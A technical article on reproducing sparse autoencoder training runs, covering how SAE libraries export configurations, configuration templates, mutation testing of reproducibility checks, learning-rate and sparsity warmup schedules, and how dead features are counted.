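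| `dict_size` | 16,384 | Computed: 32 × 512 features |
| `lr` | 0.0001 | Learning rate |
| `beta1`, `beta2` | 0.9, 0.99 | Adam's constants |
| `l1_coeff` | 0.0003 | Sparsity coefficient |
| `enc_dtype` | fp32 | Precision of the SAE, 32 bits |
| `remove_rare_dir` | false | Some treatment of rare features, switched off |
| `device` | cuda:0 | The first graphics processor |
| `name` | crate-1l_0_16384_post | Label built from the other fields |

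The file contains both the chosen values and the computed ones, which makes it easy to check. For example, a reader who had only the repository's name, which ends in "16x", would get the SAE's width wrong, because the SAE has 32 times as many features as inputs.

The file is still not enough to rerun the training. It doesn't identify the training text, the code version or the packages. It lists no warmup or decay, so either the run had none or the code sets them. The sparsity coefficient is ambiguous in the same way as in the paper by Bricken and colleagues, because the file doesn't show whether the code sums or averages the squared errors. Four more fields (dataset, dataset revision, code commit and package versions) would fill nearly all of these gaps, since the commit identifies the code that defines the loss.

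### What current tools save

SAELens writes a file called `cfg.json` alongside the weights. According to *Gemma 2b*, the model card for a set of SAELens SAEs, this file contains all the training hyperparameters and the library's version. The card's author cautions that a second exported file, which records how often the features fire, is based on too few samples and says they "wouldn't trust it". Someone who downloaded only the files would miss this warning. Since version 6, SAELens's usual loading function returns only the SAE, and users have to request the configuration separately.

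EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, develops a leaner library called sparsify. The configuration files published with the group's SAEs can be very short. The one for a layer of *sae-pythia-160m-32k* has six fields, which cover the SAE's shape and activation rule but not the data, learning rate or seed.

Readers have to work out even the width, or number of features. The library multiplies the input size by an "expansion factor" unless the user sets the number of features directly. In the Pythia file, the expansion factor is 32 and the input size is 768, which would give 24,576 features, but the file also lists 32,768. The SAE's name ends in "32k", so the expansion factor is probably a leftover default. In the file for EleutherAI's *sae-llama-3.1-8b-32x*, the number of features is 0, which apparently means "not set", and the width is 32 × 4,096, or 131,072. Resolved configurations would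 have listed the true width in both files.

The missing learning rate is harder to recover. EleutherAI's *Sparsify transformers with SAEs and transcoders*, the guide to version 1.3.0, gives a default learning rate inversely proportional to the square root of the number of features. The Llama SAE has four times as many features as the Pythia SAE, so under that rule it would get half the learning rate. But the files don't show whether these runs used the default, or whether the library had the same rule at the time.

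A third library, Marks, Karvonen and Mueller's *dictionary_learning*, saves the training hyperparameters in a `config.json` beside each set of weights. In its example script, the training text is a stream of strings, separate from the trainer's settings. The user can supply text from anywhere, but the stream has no name to export, so the user should record the dataset by hand.

The library also includes reproducible baselines trained on the language models Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. In *Adam Karvonen's Shortform*, one of the library's developers puts the cost of training six SAEs, each with about 16,000 features, on 200 million tokens from Gemma-2-2B at $1.20. At that price, a researcher can afford to test an exported configuration by running the full training.

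Hydra, a general-purpose open-source configuration tool, combines several small files, such as one for the model and one for the optimiser, into a single configuration, and lets the user override any value when starting the run. By default, it saves the combined configuration and the list of overrides in the run's output folder. If a field refers to another field's value, the saved configuration keeps the reference rather than the value. It also omits defaults that exist only in the training code.

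Experiment trackers, such as Weights & Biases and MLflow, log the settings a program passes to them along with its metrics. The log is usually stored on a server rather than with the weights, so the two can become separated. To link them, OpenMOSS's code saves the tracker's run identifier in each checkpoint, but this only helps readers who can access the log.

*A Configuration-First Framework for Reproducible, Low-Code Machine Learning* (Strnad, Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2025) describes a system that combines several such tools for radio localisation, which means working out a device's position from its radio signals. Git tracks the code, configurations and a description of the software environment, while DVC, a companion tool for large files, tracks the data and outputs. The developers rated their own system "high" for reproducibility by default and five others "medium" or "low". These ratings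 are weak evidence that the system is better, because the developers made them themselves and for their own field. Still, the system covers more of a run than any of the SAE libraries' files.

| Tool | What it saves | What the user may need to add |
|---|---|---|
| SAELens | Training settings with defaults filled in; library version | Dataset revision, other package versions, hardware |
| sparsify (the two files above) | Shape and activation rule of the SAE | Data, learning rate, seed, length of training, versions |
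| dictionary_learning | Training hyperparameters | Identity of the text, code commit, versions |
| Hydra | Combined configuration and overrides | Defaults in the code, commit, data revision, versions |
| Experiment trackers | Settings passed to them, and metrics | Anything the program did not pass |
| Git with DVC | Code, configurations, environment description, data and outputs | Hardware |

### Two ways an export can mislead

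BatchTopK is a variant of the TopK SAE that keeps the $B \times k$ largest activations across a batch of $B$ tokens, so tokens have $k$ active features on average but some have more than others. Because this rule needs a batch, SAELens saves the finished SAE as a JumpReLU SAE, which uses a fixed threshold instead and works on any amount of text.

The saved file is correct for using the SAE but not for training another one. Someone who retrained from it would choose a JumpReLU sparsity coefficient, a bandwidth and a starting threshold. The original run had neither of the first two and depended instead on $k$, which a JumpReLU SAE does not have. The average number of active features can also drift from $k$ on new text, because the threshold no longer adapts to the batch.

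Other groups make similar conversions. *Llama Scope* (2024) describes a collection of SAEs for the model Llama-3.1-8B that were trained as TopK SAEs and then converted to JumpReLU. A file with "jumprelu" in its architecture field can therefore come from at least three training methods. Publishing the training configuration as well, and labelling both files, resolves the ambiguity.

The library by Marks and colleagues can change an SAE on saving in a less visible way. If the user asks it to scale the activations during training, it adjusts the weights before saving so that the SAE works on unscaled activations. Suppose training divided every activation by $c$. Multiplying both bias vectors by $c$ does the job:

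$$\text{ReLU}\big(W_e(\mathbf{x} - c\,\mathbf{b}_d) + c\,\mathbf{b}_e\big) = c\,\mathbf{f}$$

The saved SAE now gives feature activations $c$ times as large as those in training, and its reconstructions grow to match. This is convenient for users, but anyone who continues training the saved weights on unscaled activations with the original sparsity coefficient will get a different balance between reconstruction and sparsity.

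Exports can also contain settings that had no effect on training. The file for *sae_lens_final* lists the same dead-feature window and threshold that a comment in the older SAELens tutorial marked as inactive. It also has ghost grads, a method of reviving dead features, switched off. A reader who compared two such files and found that their windows differed might wrongly attribute a difference in the features to the windows.

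The file format makes this worse. JSON doesn't allow comments, so the export includes the numbers but not the explanation in the tutorial's script. (Comments can also be wrong. One in the same script refers to 100 million training tokens, but the run uses about 123 million.) A better export would leave out inactive settings or mark them as inactive. SAELens took a step towards this by removing ghost grads in version 6.

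### Turning a configuration into a template

A resolved configuration makes a poor template because it stores calculated settings as fixed numbers. If someone loads the tutorial run's file and doubles the token budget, sparsity warmup stays at 1,500 steps and covers 2.5% of training instead of 5%. The template should set warmup to 5% of training, and each run's resolved configuration should record the resulting number of steps.

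A short template might look like this:

```yaml
template: batchtopk-sae
template_version: 3

# Left open: the user must fill these in
model: ???
layer: ???
dataset: ???
dataset_revision: ???
tokens: ???
k: ???
seed: ???

# Fixed
features_per_input: 16
scale_activations: true
lr_decay_fraction: 0.2
precision: float32
evaluation_text: heldout-v2
evaluation_tokens: 10000000
```

The fixed fields in a template are those that must match for runs to be comparable, above all the measurement rules. The open fields depend on the model or the research question. Hydra marks a required value with three question marks, and a program that tries to read the value before someone has filled it in stops with an error. This is safer than a default, which a user can overlook.

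The seed should be one of the template's open fields. The tutorial's seed, 42, reappears in *sae_lens_final* along with the other settings. If everyone who uses a template keeps its seed, they will learn little about how much the results depend on it.

Templates can also inherit from one another. A child template for a larger model might contain only its parent's name, a new learning rate and a new token budget. This makes the differences easy to see, but editing the parent also changes every child. The child should therefore name an exact version of its parent, and each run should export its full configuration, including inherited values. A template can also hold a list of values in one field. OSU NLP Group's *Module saev.config* describes a function that expands such a list into a sweep.

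Because a template is a text file, researchers can keep it in Git like any other code. Strnad and colleagues point out that a change to an experiment then appears as a short list of altered lines, which others can review. The template needs a new version number whenever a fixed value or the format changes. Instructions for reading old files also go out of date. For example, a note on the card for *Gemma 2b Residual Stream SAEs* states that the card's loading code no longer works as written and refers readers to the current tutorials.

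### Benefits and risks of shared values

Shared templates make runs easier to compare, since any difference in the results must come from the fields left open or from chance, provided the software and hardware also match. They should also reduce omissions, because a required field is hard to forget. Direct evidence is limited. Strnad and colleagues made the same series of changes to an experiment in their own system, in a notebook and in a general pipeline tool. Their system needed fewer edits when its built-in components covered the change. The number of edits measures effort, but the study didn't count omissions or mistakes.

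The main risk is that people will copy values that suited a different model. The SAELens advice to start from another SAE's settings is reasonable for a beginner, but some values don't suit a different SAE. The older tutorial's example run uses 123 million tokens, which is fine for a small demonstration. The same page recommends at least 2 billion for a JumpReLU SAE with the default bandwidth of the time, so a user who switched to one without changing the length of the run would train on only about a sixteenth of the recommended minimum.

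Two methods can help hyperparameter values transfer between layers and models. Marks and colleagues recommend scaling activations to a standard size, which they call "very helpful for hyperparameter transfer", though they give no measurements. Sparsify shares a rule for setting a value instead of a fixed number, as with its learning rate. Neither method guarantees that a value will transfer. For example, scaling removes a difference in overall size, but a token in one model may still need more active features than a token in another.

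People also cite training recipes too loosely. The card for *sae_qwen3_8b_L24_d65k_k80* (2026), a BatchTopK SAE for Qwen3-8B, describes its training as a "Karvonen-matched recipe". It gives the width, $k$, the learning rate and a budget of about 100 million tokens, but not which of Karvonen's recipes it matched or how closely. The card also credits dictionary_learning to EleutherAI, which didn't develop it. The SAE comes with a `config.json`, which is much better to cite than a person's name.

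Shared errors are harder to notice than badly chosen values. If ten groups had copied Anthropic's starting-weight formula into a template before the company corrected it, their SAEs would all have had the same fault, and any agreement between their results would have looked like confirmation. A template therefore works best for reruns and retraining. Researchers attempting a replication should question the template's fixed values as well as the ones left open.

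Moving a template to different software adds another source of variation, because two libraries can handle the same values differently. Strnad and colleagues cite an earlier study in which Gundersen's group ran the same experiment on four machine-learning platforms and found statistically significant differences in the results.

### Testing whether anyone would notice a change

Starting a run from the exported file shows that the file works today, but not that anyone would notice if a setting changed later, for instance when a colleague edits the template. Researchers can test this by deliberately changing a setting and checking whether the project's automatic checks fail, which software engineers call mutation testing.

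Shulepov (2026), in *Mutation Testing for Reproducibility Safeguards in Machine Learning Research Software*, tried it on existing machine-learning repositories. He selected 39 cases, each pairing a repository with one change and one of the repository's own tests, examples or experiments. He fixed all of these choices before running anything, so that he couldn't favour cases with striking results. There were four kinds of change:

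- raise the random seed by one;
- allow newer versions of a package where the repository had required an exact version;
- stop balancing the categories when splitting data into training and test sets;
- add one to the number of folds in cross-validation, a method that trains and tests on different parts of the data in turn.

Only 13 of the 39 repositories ran without modification. The others failed mainly because the software they relied on had changed. Limited repairs to the software environment, with no edits to the repositories' code, brought the total to 24. In one of those, relaxing the package requirement led to the same version being installed, which left 23 real changes.

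| Change | Cases selected | Real changes tested | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random seed | 13 | 8 | 0 |
| Package version | 13 | 4 | 2 |
| Balanced data split | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| Number of folds | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Total | 39 | 23 | 2 |

The repositories' own checks detected 2 of the 23 changes (8.7%). Both were changes to a package version, detected by checks that tested only whether the program finished. Such a check can catch a new package version, which can crash the program, but will almost never catch a new seed.

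Shulepov cautions that an undetected change shows only that one check missed one change, not that the repository is irreproducible or its published results wrong. Other checks in the repository might have caught it. The sample is small and not random, the four changes are limited to those a program can make automatically, and the repaired environments may differ from the originals. He draws no conclusion about which kinds of check work best.

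The checks that failed can also be defended. Eleven of the 23 were documented examples, which mostly exist to show how to use the code. Several came from general-purpose libraries, such as imbalanced-learn and TensorLy, where an example works just as well with a seed of 43 as with 42, and a check that raised an error at every new seed would be a nuisance. None of the repositories is an SAE library, so the 8.7% is not an estimate for SAE research. Still, the study makes it hard to assume that a passing test protects the settings.

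The same idea is easy to apply to an exported SAE configuration. A researcher can store the resolved configuration of a published run, have an automatic check compare it with what the program produces today, and then change one field at a time in a copy, such as the seed, the dataset revision, the sparsity coefficient or a package version. The check should fail after each change. If it passes after the sparsity coefficient changes from 5 to 6, either the check doesn't cover that field or the program gets the value from somewhere else.

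## Setting and reporting warmup

The learning rate and sparsity coefficient listed in a configuration, such as 0.0002 and 20, are the values reached after warmup. A run may spend much of its time below them, depending on how long warmup lasts. Researchers warm up both settings to keep features alive early in training, but each warmup protects against a different cause of feature death, and the evidence for each is weaker than its popularity suggests.

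### Learning-rate warmup and Adam's first step

For every weight, Adam keeps a running average $m$ of the gradient $g$ and a running average $v$ of its square:

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,g_t \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2$$

Both averages start at zero, which makes them too small at first. Adam corrects this bias by dividing them by $1-\beta_1^t$ and $1-\beta_2^t$. It then moves the weight by the learning rate $\eta$ times the corrected $m$, divided by the square root of the corrected $v$ plus a tiny constant $\epsilon$. At the first step the corrected averages are exactly $g_1$ and $g_1^2$, so the change in the weight is

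$$\Delta w_1 = -\eta\,\frac{g_1}{|g_1| + \epsilon} \approx -\eta\,\text{sign}(g_1)$$

The size of the gradient cancels out, so a weight with a gradient of 0.0001 moves as far as one with a gradient of 100. But a gradient about as small as $\epsilon$ produces a smaller step. Gao and colleagues found that averaging gradients over a batch can make them this small, so they set $\epsilon$ to $6.25 \times 10^{-10}$ to keep the steps from shrinking.

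The first step also tends to be larger than later ones. With $\beta_1 = 0.9$, $m$ later averages roughly the last ten gradients, which partly cancel if they are noisy. If they were independent with mean zero, $m$ would settle at about $\sqrt{(1-\beta_1)/(1+\beta_1)} = 0.23$ times the size of a single gradient, so the first step would be more than four times as large as a typical later one. *Analyzing & Reducing the Need for Learning Rate Warmup in GPT Training* (2024) attributes large early updates in language models mainly to the correction of $m$, which assumes that the gradient stays constant.

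An SAE with 768 inputs, scaled so that each activation vector has length $\sqrt{768}$, shows how such steps can kill a feature. A feature fires when the weighted sum of its inputs is above zero. If one step changes every weight by $\eta$ and every change lowers the sum, the sum can fall by up to $768\eta$, or 0.77 at a learning rate of 0.001. If the feature's encoder weights have length one and point in a random direction, the sum typically varies by about 1 between tokens, so half a dozen such steps in a row could push it below zero on nearly every token. Once a feature stops firing on all tokens, ReLU passes no gradient back to its encoder weights, so it usually stays dead unless the run includes a way to revive it.

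At a learning rate of 0.00005, a single step can cause a change of at most 0.04, which may be why some recipes with low learning rates work without warmup. Warmup gives similar protection at a higher rate. If the learning rate rises linearly from zero over 1,000 steps, the first 50 steps can together move a weight about as far as 1.3 steps at the full rate.

Many features can die in those 50 steps. In *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder*, Norton (2026) trained SAEs on GPT-2 small and varied the offset, which is the average activation's distance from zero divided by the spread of the activations around that average. When the offset is large, all tokens share a large common component, so one update can lower a feature's sum on all of them. At a learning rate of 0.001, 0.2% of features were dead after training at GPT-2's natural offset, 84% at four times that offset and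 99% at eight times. At the two highest offsets, most of the features that ended up dead were alive at the start and died by step 50.

These experiments varied the inputs and the learning rate rather than warmup, so they support the mechanism only indirectly. Norton also set a test in advance, reasoning that if step size is the cause, the learning rate that kills half the features should halve whenever the number of inputs doubles, which corresponds to an exponent of 1. The exponent had to fall between 0.7 and 1.3 to pass, and the result of 0.67 failed. Norton then found a flaw in the design, rotated some of the inputs and got 0.97, but this is weaker evidence than passing the original test because the correction came after the failure.

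Warmup can't save a feature that is dead before training starts. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, give a formula for the share of features that will fire on none of 100,000 tokens at the start because their sums are always negative:

$$P(\text{dead}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{4.26}{\gamma}\right)$$

Here $\gamma$ is the same ratio as Norton's offset and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For $\gamma = 0.9$, close to GPT-2's value, the formula gives about one dead feature in a million. For $\gamma = 15$, roughly the value for the protein model AlphaFold3, it gives 39%. In TopK SAEs, features that are positive but never rank among the largest are also dead. Subtracting the average activation from the inputs cut the initial share of dead features on AlphaFold3 from 98% to under 5%. A researcher who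 sees many dead features should therefore count them at step zero before lengthening the warmup.

### Why a full sparsity penalty at the start is harmful

Suppose a feature with decoder direction $\mathbf{d}_i$, of length one, fires on a token, and let $\mathbf{r} = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}$ be the part of the activation that the SAE has not yet reconstructed. Raising $f_i$ slightly reduces the squared error at a rate of $2\,\mathbf{r}\cdot\mathbf{d}_i$ and raises the L1 penalty at a rate of $\lambda$. The feature's activation on that token therefore grows only if

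$$2\,\mathbf{r}\cdot\mathbf{d}_i > \lambda$$

A trained feature points in a direction that is common in the data, so $\mathbf{r}\cdot\mathbf{d}_i$ is large when it fires. A new feature's direction is random, so it contributes little but is subject to the same penalty. If $\lambda$ is high from the first step, training lowers the new feature's activation on nearly every token and may stop it from firing at all before it has learned a useful direction.

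To estimate this effect roughly, assume that activations have length $\sqrt{n}$, that their overlap with a random direction follows a standard normal distribution, that the encoder starts as a copy of the decoder, and that the reconstruction is still close to zero. With $\lambda = 5$, the overlap must exceed 2.5, which happens on only 1.2% of the tokens where the feature fires. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a tenth of the way through a warmup, the condition holds on 80% of them. Real activations aren't this regular, but the gap is large enough to show that the effect can be strong.

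The best controlled evidence that the direction of an L0 warmup matters comes from a toy experiment by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso. They built artificial data from 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average, and trained BatchTopK SAEs on it. L0 started at either 20 or 2, moved steadily to the correct value of 11 over 25,000 steps, and stayed there for another 5,000. The SAE that started too dense learned the correct features, but the one that started too sparse still had many wrong ones at the end.

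These results suggest that an SAE can't easily unlearn the mixed features it learns while its L0 is too low, which supports starting with weak sparsity. However, the experiment did not test a rising L1 coefficient, and its data were much simpler than a language model's activations. The run that started with a low L0 might also have recovered with more than 5,000 steps at the correct L0.

A TopK SAE has no sparsity coefficient to warm up, but it can start with a large $k$. *Llama Scope* lowers $k$ from the full input dimension to its final value over the first 10% of steps, and reports that this improves convergence. Reporting only the final $k$ omits this schedule.

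The two warmups can also interfere with each other. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) tested this by gradually removing weights from a small language model over 4,000 training steps. Some learning-rate warmup always helped, but results got worse as it grew from 10% to 50% of the run. The paper's explanation is that the model was already very sparse while its learning rate was still too low to repair the damage. Removing weights differs from penalising activations, so the result may not carry over to SAEs, but it is still a reason to report both schedules together and to check how strong the penalty is when the learning rate reaches its full value.

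### What SAE researchers have seen

When Marks and colleagues wrote the dictionary_learning library, they found that Adam killed too many features in the first few steps, before its averages had settled. They added a brief linear learning-rate warmup to fix this, but didn't publish a comparison with and without it. Even with warmup, only 12% to 23% of features were alive after training in their first wide SAEs, which had 32,768 features. They attributed this to a sparsity coefficient that was too high.

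Arthur Conmy, an interpretability researcher, did make a comparison in *My best guess at the important tricks for training 1L SAEs*. He trained SAEs on a one-layer language model with a recipe close to that of Bricken and colleagues, but added a learning-rate warmup that their paper did not use. The learning rate started at a tenth of its full value and rose along a cosine curve over 1,000 steps. He repeated the warmup after each resampling, when the program resets dead features.

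With warmup, SAEs with about 131,000 features preserved more of the language model's performance when their reconstructions replaced its activations. Conmy also tested SAEs half that width. He ranked warmup third in importance, behind SAE width and resampling.

Conmy warns that he wrote the post quickly and stopped many runs early. Uneven run lengths probably don't explain the result, since the runs without warmup trained for longer and still did worse. A bigger limitation is that he introduced the initial warmup and the restarts together, so either could have produced the gain. He also measured sparsity and preserved performance, which may not reflect how interpretable the features are. He was less sure about the learning rate. Lower rates seemed to kill fewer features quickly, but those runs, which he stopped early, ended with a higher L0 and no better performance.

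Restarting the warmup might help in part because Adam can make a large first update to a feature that has had no gradient for thousands of steps. By then, both of the feature's averages are close to zero and the bias correction has almost no effect. If the next gradient is $g$, then $m$ is $0.1g$ and $v$ is $0.001g^2$ (with the usual constants of 0.9 and 0.999), so the weight moves by $0.1/\sqrt{0.001}$, or about 3.2, times the learning rate. Resetting the averages to zero during resampling has the same result unless the program also resets Adam's step count.

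*Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) also attributes dead features to large updates after a period of inactivity, although it says momentum accumulates during that period, when it actually shrinks. The paper reports substantially fewer dead features in large SAEs after switching to SparseAdam, an optimiser that updates a feature's weights and averages only when the feature is active. If this result holds generally, the choice of optimiser could change how much warmup an SAE needs.

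Gao and colleagues show that warmup isn't always necessary. By default they used neither learning-rate warmup nor decay. When they initialized the encoder as a copy of the decoder, added a loss term that trains dead features, or did both, the number of dead features rose sharply early in training and then fell. In their largest SAE, with 16 million features, 7% were dead. The rest of their recipe reversed most of the early deaths, so a warmup that makes a clear difference in Conmy's recipe may do little in theirs. Neither study tested warmup in the other's setting.

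### Comparing published recipes

Anthropic has published two sparsity warmups of very different lengths. In April 2024, Conerly and colleagues raised the sparsity coefficient from zero to its final value over the first 5% of steps. Fewer than 1% of their features were dead at the end, but they had also changed the starting weights and the penalty and hadn't tested every choice separately, so the result can't be attributed to the warmup alone. In January 2025, Conerly and colleagues raised the coefficient over the entire run, again without extensive tests of each choice.

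Other groups have borrowed from both. SAELens warms up the sparsity coefficient over 5% of the run in its basic example and over the full run in its version of Anthropic's JumpReLU recipe. Its example of the older JumpReLU method doesn't set a sparsity warmup, so the library's default applies. *Self-Ablating Transformers* (2025) used SAELens with a 5,000-step sparsity warmup. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which trains SAEs on image models, warms up the coefficient over the whole run. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for comparing SAEs, uses fixed numbers of steps for both warmups.

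Suppose a linear sparsity warmup takes up a fraction $w$ of the run. The coefficient averages half its final value during the warmup and equals its final value afterwards, so its average over the run is

$$\lambda_{\text{average}} = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}w + (1 - w)\right)\lambda_{\text{final}} = \left(1 - \tfrac{w}{2}\right)\lambda_{\text{final}}$$

| Recipe | Steps in run | Learning-rate warmup | Sparsity warmup | Average coefficient, as share of final |
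|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conerly and colleagues, April 2024 | 200,000 (default) | None listed | First 5% | 97.5% |
| Conerly and colleagues, January 2025 | Varies | None listed | Whole run | 50% |
| SAELens, basic example | 30,000 | 0 steps | 1,500 steps (5%) | 97.5% |
| *Self-Ablating Transformers* | 100,000 | 0 steps | 5,000 steps (5%) | 97.5% |
| *SAEBench* | About 244,000 | 1,000 steps (0.4%) | 5,000 steps (2%) | 99% |
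| *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* | About 6,100 | 500 steps (8%) | Whole run | 50% |

Two runs with the same final coefficient can therefore differ by a factor of almost two in average penalty. Doubling the coefficient in the whole-run version would match the averages, but the runs would still differ because the penalty would fall mostly late in training for one SAE and stay steady throughout for the other.

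The difference is a little larger when the learning rate is taken into account. Both Anthropic recipes reduce the learning rate linearly to zero over the last 20% of training, so the whole-run warmup in the January 2025 recipe applies its highest coefficients while the learning rate is falling and reaches the stated value only as the SAE stops learning. Weighted by learning rate, the average coefficient is 45% of its final value with the whole-run warmup and 97% with the 5% warmup.

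A whole-run warmup also makes early stopping risky. If a run stops halfway, its sparsity coefficient has reached only half the value listed in the configuration, whereas a run with a 5% warmup has already trained at the full value for most of its length. Checkpoints from a whole-run warmup differ in both sparsity coefficient and training time, so they are poor evidence for the effect of more data alone.

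A warmup with a fixed number of steps takes up a larger share of a shorter run. A 1,000-step warmup is about 3% of a 30,000-step run but 20% of a 5,000-step run. If someone cut the *SAEBench* recipe to 10 million tokens for a quick test, the run would end after 4,883 steps, before its 5,000-step sparsity warmup finished. The sparsity coefficient would average 49% of its intended final value, compared with 99% in the full run, so comparing the two runs would mix the effect of less data with that of a weaker penalty.

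The number of tokens a warmup covers also depends on batch size. A thousand steps cover 2 million tokens in *SAEBench* and would cover 131 million at the batch size Gao and colleagues used for most of their experiments. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which trained SAEs on the Qwen3 language models, used a 1,000-step learning-rate warmup covering 20 million tokens and a 2,000-step sparsity warmup covering 41 million. It also set $\beta_1$ to zero, so $m$ is the latest gradient and needs no correction. The usual argument about a mis-corrected $m$ therefore doesn't apply, though the first step would still be full-sized without warmup.

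### How a fixed warmup distorted a scaling law

The best-documented case of warmup changing a research conclusion comes from language-model training. A developer with a fixed amount of computation has to choose between a larger model and more training text. Researchers describe the best choice with a power law, in which the optimal model size $N^*$ depends on the compute budget $C$:

$$N^* \propto C^a$$

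In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI estimated $a$ at 0.88. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind put it at about 0.5. With 100 times as much compute, under the first estimate, the model should be 58 times as large and trained on 1.7 times as much text. Under the second, both the model and the amount of text should be 10 times as large. The first estimate influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models, which were too large for the amount of text they were trained on if the second estimate is right.

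Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the high exponent came from the learning-rate decay, which Kaplan and colleagues hadn't matched to the length of each run. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested this and other explanations with more than 900 training runs, using two datasets and models with 5 million to 901 million parameters. They first reproduced the high exponent, then corrected the suspected causes one after another.

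| Setup | Exponent, OpenWebText2 | Exponent, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction of Kaplan and colleagues | 0.864 | 0.835 |
| Count the last layer's computation | 0.699 | 0.706 |
| Also shorten warmup for smaller models | 0.603 | 0.602 |
| Also match the decay to each run | 0.574 | 0.571 |
| Tune the optimiser for each model size, with no decay | 0.518 | 0.497 |

The first correction is to count the computation in the layer that turns a model's internal activations into predictions, which Kaplan and colleagues left out. That layer accounts for roughly 90% of the total computation in the smallest models and about 10% in the largest.

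The second problem is warmup. Kaplan and colleagues used 3,000 warmup steps for every model, which is 1.57 billion tokens at their batch size. By the rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 5 million parameters should train on about 100 million tokens in total. That is 191 steps, and the learning rate would have reached only 6% of its full value by the end. Small models therefore did best when they trained far longer than they should have needed to, to get out of warmup. This problem faded with larger budgets, so the best amount of text grew slowly and the best model size grew fast, which inflated the exponent for model size.

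Porian and colleagues instead set the number of warmup tokens equal to the number of parameters. The smallest model then warmed up for about 10 steps and the largest for about 1,700. The exponent fell by about 0.1 on both datasets.

Matching the decay to each run, which Hoffmann and colleagues had proposed as the explanation, changed the exponent by only about 0.03. For the last row of the table, Porian and colleagues dropped decay altogether and tuned the learning rate, batch size and $\beta_2$ for each model size. Compared with the warmup row, this lowered the RefinedWeb exponent by 0.105. The warmup correction had lowered it by 0.104, and counting the last layer had lowered it by 0.129. These amounts depend on the order of the corrections, because each was added on top of the previous ones. When Porian and colleagues kept the tuned optimiser but restored the old warmup and the old way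 of counting computation, the exponent rose to 0.717, close to the 0.73 that Kaplan and colleagues got when they adjusted their own result for batch size.

Porian and colleagues expect the problem to shrink with scale, because any fixed warmup eventually becomes a small part of the run. In their experiments, shortening the warmup greatly improved the small models and barely affected the large ones. The experiments were about as large as Kaplan and colleagues' but much smaller than Hoffmann and colleagues'.

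A separate study by Pearce and Song, done at about the same time, supports part of this account. Using models of up to 5 million parameters, they also identified the last layer as a cause and found that tuning the learning rate mattered. Their reproduction reached an exponent of about 0.73 instead of 0.88, and they didn't identify warmup as a cause, so their study doesn't independently check the warmup correction. According to Porian and colleagues, the long warmup and the incomplete count also affected work by Henighan and colleagues, who studied a variety of tasks beyond language and found scaling laws roughly consistent with the adjusted law of Kaplan and colleagues.

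Kaplan and colleagues reported their 3,000 warmup steps in the paper, which let Porian and colleagues reproduce the result and find the fault four years later. SAE researchers face the same risk if they compare SAEs of different sizes or token budgets but keep the number of warmup steps fixed. Reporting the warmup as a share of each run, alongside the number of steps, would make such a problem much easier to spot.

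### What a report needs

"Linear warmup, 1,000 steps" leaves out several things that a reader needs to repeat the run. A complete entry gives these fields for each warmup:

- **Shape.** A linear rise and a cosine rise of the same length spend different amounts of time at low values. The word can even refer to a delay. In *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), some models start reweighting their penalties only "after a warmup period".
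- **Length and unit.** The length needs its unit, plus the batch size and total steps for converting it.
- **Start value.** Conmy's warmup starts at a tenth of the full learning rate. Over the first 50 steps, it can move a weight as far as 5.1 full-size steps, compared with 1.3 for a linear warmup from zero. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) gives a starting learning rate of $10^{-11}$, and states that its penalties also rise from zero over the same 1,000 steps.
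- **Restarts.** Warmup may restart after every resampling, or when a user resumes training from a checkpoint.

Papers also need to report what the learning rate does after warmup. *Self-Ablating Transformers* lists its learning-rate scheduler as "Constant" but also lists 20,000 decay steps, so a reader has to check the library to learn whether the rate falls. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) states explicitly that its 1,000-step linear warmup follows the sparsify library, but that its learning rate then stays constant instead of decaying as it does in the library.

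Some optimisers have a warmup built in. *Why Warmup the Learning Rate?* (2024) describes GI-Adam, a version of Adam that starts $v$ at the first squared gradient instead of zero but keeps the bias correction. This multiplies the learning rate by $\sqrt{1-\beta_2^t}$. With $\beta_2 = 0.999$, the effective rate is 3% of its full value at step 1, 31% at step 100 and 80% at step 1,000. A configuration for such a run could correctly list zero warmup steps, but someone who repeated the run with ordinary Adam would start at the full rate.

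In a configuration file, Conmy's learning-rate warmup combined with a 5% sparsity warmup might look like this for a 100,000-step run:

```yaml
total_steps: 100000
tokens_per_batch: 4096

learning_rate_warmup:
  shape: cosine
  start_fraction: 0.1
  steps: 1000
  restart: after_each_resampling

sparsity_warmup:
  shape: linear
  start_fraction: 0.0
  steps: 5000            # 5% of total_steps
  restart: never
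```

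## Stating how dead features are counted

Researchers often judge a warmup, or a whole training recipe, by how many features are dead at the end, but that number depends on how they count. Neel Nanda found no dead features in his replication. He would have reported more than half of them as dead if he had used the threshold of 0.0001 from the older SAELens tutorial.

Many recipes also use the rule for counting dead features to choose which features to revive during training, so changing the rule changes the SAE itself as well as the reported number. Some groups use different settings for revival and reporting. Simon and colleagues treat a feature as dead during training once it has gone 256,000 examples without firing, but they report the percentage of features that never fire on 100,000 held-out examples. The SAELens tutorial has separate windows for statistics and revival, though it sets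 both to 1,000.

### Ways to revive a feature

Bricken and colleagues resampled dead features, giving them new weights that fit inputs the autoencoder had reconstructed poorly. Their window of 12,500 steps covered about 102 million tokens. *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (2026) cites their method but uses a window of 1,000 steps and checks for dead features every 500 steps, so a reader relying on the citation alone would get both numbers wrong.

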